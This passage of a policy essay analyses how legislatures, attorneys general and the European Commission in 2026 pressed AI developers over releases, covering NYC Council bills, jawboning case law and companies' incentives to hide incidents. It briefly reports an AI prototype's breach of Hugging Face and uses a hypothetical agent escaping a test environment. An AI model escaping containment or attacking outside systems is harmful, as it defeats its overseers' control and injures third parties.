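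That day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges".

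A developer that had to answer senators' questions that month therefore had little reason to fear that a bad answer would lead to a law that year.

### No agreement by December

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but they had not agreed on a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Mills's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026) quotes Senator Brian Schatz calling it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until next year, but his party would not control the Senate's agenda until then.

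The most developed proposal in the House was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with bipartisan support. It would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover a dangerous test inside a company, whereas in 2026 Congress could only ask OpenAI about such a test.

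The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build new models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Doing so would please more Democrats but could lose the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.

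Maria Cantwell, the expected chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework would require developers to promptly report incidents such as losing control of an agent. Cantwell had criticised the light-touch approach and wanted independent testing, so a committee bill in 2027 may well be stricter than the one Cruz was negotiating.

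Senator John Hickenlooper proposed putting AI under one select committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. If the Senate let the committee write bills, the senators who exposed a problem could also draft the remedy. Cruz said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel there to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

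### New York City's ten bills

The New York City Council connected its questions to legislation more closely than Congress did. Speaker Julie Menin announced a package of AI bills on 25 September, ten days before the council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The council considered the bills at the same hearing, so members could ask the companies about rules the council might soon vote on.

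Introduction 2602, the bill that bears most directly on releases, would prohibit anyone from marketing, selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Validators would examine performance, privacy, safety and unequal effects on different groups, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Tomkowitz (2026) commented on most of the package for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in the testimony *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

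| Bills | Main subject | Chamber of Commerce's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Outside validation before sale or deployment | Could work as a pre-approval system; limit it to high-risk uses |
| 2600 and 2605 | Lawsuits by people harmed, and rewards for complainants | Opposed |
| 2601 and 504 | Incident reports and deepfakes | Supports the aims, but wants time to verify facts and narrower rules |
| 2599 and 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | Could cover routine software |

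The other bills include protection for employees and contractors who report AI dangers, an aim the Chamber supported.

The penalty under 2602 would be up to $25,000 per violation, so its effect would depend on how the city counted violations. A single $25,000 fine for launching a model without validation would be trivial for a frontier developer. If the city counted each of 1,000 business customers as a separate violation, the fine could reach $25 million. Lawsuits could cost even more, because another bill would let people sue a company that failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. Members of the public who reported a violation could receive 25% of what the city recovered, which would give them a reason to keep checking products after the council turned to other matters.

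The council was still considering all ten bills in mid-October, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, and no vote on them had become public by early December. The companies still had reason to take the package seriously. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported that in November the council voted 44–5 for another of Menin's bills, a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices. Overriding a mayor's veto takes 34 of the 51 members, ten fewer than voted for that bill.

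### Can a city control a release?

The objection that a worldwide release is not a city matter applies to these bills as well as the council's questions. Menin told Gioino that New York already regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons (*New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, 2026). The city also has a precedent in Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated hiring tools to combat discrimination. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. But that law applies to hiring in the city, while a frontier developer usually offers the same model everywhere.

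A developer could challenge Introduction 2602 under the rule that New York's cities may not pass local laws that conflict with state law. The state's RAISE Act does not require approval for a launch, and the developer could argue that the state had considered stricter rules and rejected them. The city might reply that its bill also covers privacy and discrimination, which are not the RAISE Act's main concern. The developer could also argue that the bill burdens interstate commerce, since it might have to change its national launch to satisfy one city.

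Some critics doubt the policy is wise, even if it is legal. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) argued that requiring a city permit for every AI tool would hurt startups most. OpenAI could pay for a validator more easily than a company with five employees. An exemption for small companies would answer much of this objection and leave the council with fewer products to check.

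The federal government might also intervene. The Trump administration has a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and Colorado greatly weakened its law five weeks after the task force sued. A city would have even less money than a state for such a fight. Developers therefore face bills that may well pass the New York council but could spend years in court and might not survive.

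### Attorneys general send a letter, then a subpoena

Attorneys general can investigate AI developers without waiting for a new law. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demanded records about advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, how the company keeps users engaged, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating "constructively".

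Congress's work probably had little influence on the investigation, which ran at the same time. Hawley's subcommittee heard from bereaved parents in September 2025, but attorneys general had already written to AI companies about children's safety that August. The 42-state coalition sent OpenAI and four other developers a warning letter in December and issued the subpoena six months later.

Representative Casar also began with a letter, but when OpenAI failed to answer most of it, he could only send another. The two inquiries covered different subjects, so the subpoena may not be why OpenAI took a more cooperative tone with the states. The states could also hurt the company in a way that Casar could not, because OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares about a week before the subpoena, and a company has to tell investors about an investigation of that size. The coalition of attorneys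 general was too large to come from one party, so OpenAI could not expect an election to end the inquiry.

### California and the European Commission turn to the breach

The July breach led to enforcement as well as letters. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Congress does not appear to have supplied the evidence, since OpenAI and METR had published their accounts in August and no documents from Hawley's investigation had become public. If the case goes ahead, lawyers could obtain internal messages under a judge's supervision, including some that OpenAI withheld from members of Congress. Senators could then learn more about the breach from the lawsuit.

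The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg story of 4 December that Reuters summarised. By mid-October it had reportedly asked the companies how they test and contain their models. This inquiry, too, seems to have followed the companies' disclosures of the breaches rather than a hearing. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states had passed earlier, made the inquiry possible.

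The act may not cover the conduct that worries the Commission. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. Since most of the July attack came from an unreleased prototype, OpenAI could make a reasonable case that the exemption applies. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could restrict a finished model but would have much less power over the experiments that preceded it.

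Britain has no comparable enforcer, because AISI cannot block a model. A developer that ignored MPs risked bad publicity and a stricter bill later, but not the large fine it risked by ignoring the Commission. Legislators in California and Europe therefore seem to have made misconduct riskier for developers mostly through laws they had already passed. Testimony from a hearing helps an enforcer only if the law covers the conduct it describes.

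### Vetoes make new laws less likely

Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need many Republican votes to pass a law that Trump opposes. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Some Republicans, including Hawley, want AI rules, but a developer can reasonably expect that few would vote to override Trump's veto.

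Under divided government, a hearing may be less likely to lead to a statute, which makes it easier for a developer to ignore. Developers may also face more hearings, though, because Democrats who cannot pass laws can still investigate.

A veto can protect companies even where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. On 20 November New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that the state legislature had passed almost unanimously. The bill would have required AI platforms to warn users on screen that answers might be inaccurate, as ChatGPT already does. Its sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them both, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

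Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied Hochul to reject the bill. Hochul said it was too broad and might violate free speech protections, which may have been the real reason. The companies avoided a rule that nearly every legislator supported. Vanel hoped to negotiate a compromise the next year, so they could still face a rule, but the governor would have a large say in its wording.

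### Elections change how long a company can wait

In September the House planned to meet for only one week before the elections and the Senate for three. A developer that faced difficult questions that month could expect members to leave Washington before they could pass anything. Every bill that has not passed by 3 January will lapse.

A developer asked the same questions in February 2027 will face the same committees for almost two years. Voters have also given members a reason to persist. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although the question did not separate worries about electricity bills from those about model releases. Hickenlooper told Senate leaders that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities.

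The elections may matter more in the states, where Trump has no veto. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, which gives them a better chance of passing laws like California's. A federal law overriding state rules, or successful lawsuits by the Justice Department, would remove much of this threat, so the dispute over state laws may affect developers' behaviour more than any single hearing does.

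### Companies spend on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spent money to influence who would write the rules. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others were backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposed strict AI regulation and had more than $100 million for the midterms. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

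Spending against regulation makes a hearing easier for developers to ignore if it leaves legislators afraid to follow the hearing with a bill. Critics of the industry still won seats in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat, and many successful Democrats had promised tougher rules. But we cannot tell from these results how many other candidates stayed quiet about AI to avoid attack ads. Anthropic's donation also shows that developers do not always lobby together, so a legislator who proposes a testing law may find one willing to help fund the campaign.

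### Fear of China can block a rule or speed one up

Johnson's main argument against a moratorium on AI development was that America would "lose our edge to China". Cruz also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China when he blocked Warner's bill. A developer can use this argument at a hearing to present a delayed release as a national loss. The argument is strongest against a long pause that binds only American companies and much weaker against a rule such as incident reporting, which need not delay a launch.

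The same fear made Congress more willing to restrict Nvidia. In November, members of both parties pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported that Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the addition. A president finds that bill harder to veto because it also authorises the year's military programmes. Nvidia's friendship with Trump did not protect it, and the company announced new compliance measures before Jensen Huang testified. An AI developer would face a similar risk if a hearing showed that its carelessness had let China obtain a model, because the usual argument against regulation would then count against the company.

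## When does legislative scrutiny mislead, coerce or discourage disclosure?

Legislators' questions can make a developer more careful, but the same questions can also lead it to suppress lawful speech, hide its failures, make promises it will not keep or withhold a product that people need. American courts have dealt with the first of these dangers since the 1960s. There is less evidence on the other three.

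### When a request becomes censorship

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing lawful speech. Officials also may not force a private company to suppress it for them. Informal pressure on companies, known as jawboning, is often legal, so courts have had to decide when it becomes coercion.

The leading case is *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that informal censorship by the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality was unconstitutional, even though the commission could not prosecute anyone. The state legislature had created the commission to keep indecent publications away from children. The commission wrote to distributors about books and magazines it disliked, many of which were not obscene. It told them that the police had its list and that, if they cooperated, it would not need to recommend prosecution.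 Police officers then visited the distributors to check whether they had complied.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of coercing companies she regulated into cutting ties with it because of its advocacy. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. According to the ruling, as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024), an official may criticise a view forcefully but may not use state power to punish or suppress it.

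The Ninth Circuit's *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023), unlike those two cases, involved a legislator's letter. In September 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive about a book that disputed the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. She asked the company to review its algorithms and to publish, within 14 days, a plan to stop them directing customers to such books. The book's authors and publisher sued her. The appeals court considered four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. It found that Warren had tried to persuade Amazon, not coerce it.

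In May 2026, House members Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, sent a comparable letter asking seven AI companies how they would keep political bias and false election information out of their models' answers, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Press Big AI CEOs on Election Protection Steps*.

| Factor | Warren to Amazon | Lawler and Gottheimer to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
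| Wording | Harsh criticism, then a request | An offer to work together, then requests for information and commitments |
| Power over the company | None on her own | None on their own |
| Did the company feel threatened? | No evidence that it did | No evidence that they did |
| Consequences of refusing | None mentioned | A warning that companies might "be forced to address it" later |

The AI letter would very probably pass the test too, but not all of its requests were necessarily wise. The two members wanted the companies to set up procedures for correcting errors reported by campaigns or elected officials, and to promise not to down-rank candidates' official websites. Every House seat was up for election that November. A company that gave politicians too much say over answers about themselves would serve its users badly, even if the request was lawful.

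Lawful pressure can also lead to the removal of lawful speech. Barnes & Noble took the vaccine book off its website the day after Warren published her letter to Amazon, although she had asked Barnes & Noble for nothing. The court thought persuasion or fear of a public backlash was a more likely explanation than coercion. Its answer to people troubled by this is that elected officials have to be able to rally public opinion, and that a rule against doing so would cut off political debate.

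One of the judges, Mark Bennett, agreed with the result but was less comfortable with the letter. He pointed out that a single senator can ask prosecutors to investigate, press for hearings and subpoenas, or introduce a hostile bill. Warren also belonged to the majority and sat on a relevant subcommittee. By this reasoning, an AI company could reasonably find a letter from a chair who can issue subpoenas alone more threatening than the same letter from a minority member. Repeated demands would make coercion easier to prove.

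Senator Blackburn's demand that Google shut down Gemma was blunter than Warren's request, but it concerned a fabricated accusation of a crime. The senators who wrote about Grok objected partly to sexualised images of children. The First Amendment gives little or no protection to either kind of material, so neither letter is a good example of officials suppressing an opinion.

It is also unsettled how far the First Amendment covers chatbot output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this output is protected. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that chatbots work more like interactive services than public squares and deserve much weaker protection. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, a district court let the case proceed despite a First Amendment defense, but the parties settled before it went further. Legislators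 avoid most of this uncertainty when they ask which tests a developer ran before a release and who approved the release, because those questions do not require any change to the model's output.

Officials with direct power over a company pose a greater danger. Missouri's attorney general pressed AI companies over their chatbots' answers about President Trump. The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that the power to enforce consumer law does not entitle an attorney general to suppress speech by threatening an investigation (*The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*).

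Federal officials went further in June 2026. They asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily, then imposed export controls when Amodei refused (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned any restriction. Because Anthropic's refusal had led to export controls, OpenAI could hardly treat this as an ordinary request. But the officials said they were concerned about security, so a court might not see the case as censorship.

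### Two congressional responses to jawboning

In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee began asking whether the Biden administration had pressed AI companies to censor their models. Its Republican chair, Jim Jordan, wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. He asked for five years of documents about moderating or restricting AI models' inputs or outputs, including internal discussions of the administration's requests. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* described the demands as subpoenas. The committee's own list, *Letters*, records them as letters asking for information, and labels other demands from the same weeks as subpoenas.

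Congress has a legitimate interest in whether officials coerced companies, and Jordan asked for documents, not for changes to any model. But such an inquiry can itself put pressure on companies. If a company expects to hand over its discussions of harmful bias, its staff may avoid the subject, or loosen a filter for fear of being accused of censorship. No public evidence shows that any of the sixteen companies did so because of these letters. Any that had would have struggled to get a remedy, since companies generally cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena, even though it is more forceful than anything Warren sent.

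In June, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which would let people sue federal agencies and employees who coerce broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into changing lawful content. It would also create a public record of officials' communications with these companies about such content. One reason for a new law is that courts have left important questions open. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Biden administration had coerced social media companies, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek the order they wanted (Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*).

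The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 in September. The bill exempts actions under a federal law, but no federal law sets standards for AI. Maria Cantwell therefore objected that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, the company or a user could sue the employee. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on the point, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

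Cantwell's example probably overstates the risk, since the bill as introduced prohibits coercion, not simple requests. But it defines coercion to include implying that something unfavourable might happen, so cautious government testers might avoid suggesting a fix to a developer. The text does not mention members of Congress, who could probably still demand a fix publicly in letters like Warren's.

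### The company that reports gets the letter

Legislative scrutiny can discourage a developer from disclosing an incident, because disclosure gives legislators something to investigate that they might otherwise never learn about. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and does no lasting damage. If the company discloses the escape, it expects lawyers, investigations and lost business to cost $20 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and the cover-up would then bring the total cost to $100 million. The expected cost of silence is $10 million, so a company that considered only money would say nothing.

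A law that requires disclosure does not automatically reverse this calculation.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $20 million | 10% of $100 million = $10 million | Silence |
| Duty to report, with a $1 million fine | $20 million | 10% of $101 million = $10.1 million | Silence |
| Same duty, with audits that raise the chance of discovery to 30% | $20 million | 30% of $101 million = $30.3 million | Disclosure |
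| Same duty without audits, but every developer reports | $5 million | 10% of $101 million = $10.1 million | Disclosure |

A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California, makes almost no difference in this example. At a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to change the developer's decision. Audits help by making silence riskier. Reporting by every developer also helps, because a committee that receives similar reports from five companies has less reason to single one out. The example ignores that many companies would obey a reporting law simply because it is the law. But a legal duty covers only the incidents that the statute defines, so developers would still decide whether to reveal many near misses.

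There is no documented case of an AI developer concealing an incident because it feared a legislative inquiry. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful concealment would leave little evidence. The events of 2026 partly fit the objection, since the House Democrats sent their questions about breaches to the two companies that had disclosed them, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still published its technical report after receiving those questions, but it had less to gain from silence than the company in the example because Hugging Face had already revealed the intrusion.

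The closest evidence is about government officials. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) cites press reports that European Commission staff who enforce the EU's rules for online platforms had moved from email to an encrypted app because they feared American scrutiny, and that many had set their messages to delete automatically. Jordan responded by reminding ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that his subpoenas also covered those messages. The account is second-hand and comes from the staff's political opponents. Still, it is plausible that people who expect investigators to read their messages may stop keeping them, and AI companies could do the same.

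Legislators can reduce the incentive to hide incidents without waiting for a law. A committee could put the same questions about containment failures to every frontier developer, including those that have reported nothing. A knowingly false answer would be a crime, so hiding an incident would become riskier. Members can also make clear that they expect openness. Four senators from both parties urged companies to keep publishing safety information about their models, which they compared to nutrition labels on food, according to the Office of Senator Britt. If a committee then treats prompt, complete reports more leniently than late ones, developers also have less to lose by disclosing.

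### When a promise replaces a law

A company can make a concession while legislators are considering a bill, then weaken it after the bill fails. No AI company is known to have done this. The closest case is Anthropic's promise to pause unsafe development. The company made it in 2023, when Congress was discussing licences for frontier models, and dropped it in February 2026, when Congress had little interest in licensing. But there is no evidence that the promise had prevented a law.

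In other cases, officials opened investigations even after companies made concessions. Hawley began investigating Meta after the company deleted the chatbot rules that caused the scandal. The European Commission opened its investigation of X after X announced its restrictions on Grok. A partial fix may delay further scrutiny for less time than companies hope, at least while reporters are still testing the product.

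Whether legislators should accept a concession depends largely on how long it will last. Suppose a law would prevent 80 injuries a year for ten years but has only a 25% chance of passing, so it can be expected to prevent 200 injuries. A company then offers a filter that prevents 50 injuries a year, and the offer cuts the law's chance of passing to 10%. If the company loosens the filter after two years, so that it prevents only 10 a year, the filter prevents 180 injuries over the decade. With a 90% chance of preventing 180 injuries and a 10% chance that the law passes and prevents 800, the expected total is 242, so the public is better off with the concession. If the company removes the filter after two years, the expected total falls to 170, and legislators would have done better to refuse.

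Legislators can rarely know in advance which of these will happen, so they have good reason to keep some threat in place. Lau and colleagues report that when the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to meet its commitments. A committee can't reimpose export controls, but it can keep a bill on its agenda until independent tests show that the promised change works. It can also accept the concession as a temporary measure and write it into the bill, which would apply the same requirement to competitors that had promised nothing.

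### Vivid harms and lost benefits

Legislators may pursue a harm because it makes a good story, while a more serious one gets less attention. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues' November roundup, the push in Congress for investigations and tighter export controls grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The affair raised a real security question, but the possible diversion of advanced chips was a serious concern regardless.

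The example also supports a reply to the objection, because a vivid story led members to a serious subject, and something similar could happen with AI releases. A false allegation about a senator is a small harm compared with a cyberattack on a hospital, but questions about either could reveal that a developer launched a model without checking a known weakness. However, members may stop once the company has fixed the embarrassing example, particularly since hearings on problems encourage speeches. Vivid harms can also be serious. The deaths that parents described to senators had already happened, whereas estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic depend on much less certain evidence.

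The agenda for 2027 could divide legislators' attention among too many subjects. The tracker by Hendrix and Jackson includes demands about Google's use of AI in schools, surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security's contractors, and the Nvidia affair. These are reasonable subjects, but a committee can pursue any of them without learning how a developer decides that a frontier model is safe to release.

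The objection also applies to pressure for caution. When a company delays a useful model, programmers, scientists and patients wait longer to benefit from it. A committee will tend to hear more about harm from release than harm from delay, because people harmed by a released model can testify at a hearing, while those who would have benefited from a delayed one usually do not know it.

Early release can improve safety too. Users find faults that testers missed, and the developer of a hosted model can correct them while the model is still fairly weak. If competitors already sell equivalent models, withholding one more gives up its benefits and barely reduces the risk.

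Suppose a new model would bring its users $500 million in benefits each month. A one-month delay for extra testing is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than that, for example by lowering the chance of a $50 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. A reduction that large seems unlikely for a modest update to a hosted chatbot, but it may be quite plausible for an open-weight model with new biological abilities, which the developer could not recall.

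So far, legislators have done little to keep useful frontier models off the market. The clearest example of the harm from doing so came from the executive branch's export controls on Anthropic. The legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government, claiming that the controls threatened its existence because its developers in Canada had lost access. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Four House members from both parties then argued for release by demanding the legal basis for the controls and a timetable for restoring access.

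Representative Lori Trahan objected to the way the administration was choosing who could use new models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint points to the best argument for legislative involvement, which is that people accountable to voters should decide how much risk others bear so that a model's users can benefit sooner. Technical experts can estimate how much a delay would reduce a risk, but they cannot settle that question. Voters can remove legislators but not a developer's managers, who have a financial interest in the answer. Legislators also have to hear from people who want the product.

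That argument supports a law, or a report that a committee has debated and approved, more strongly than it supports a demand from one member. A senator who tells a company to withdraw a model has won an election in one state but has not had to persuade a majority of colleagues to support the demand.
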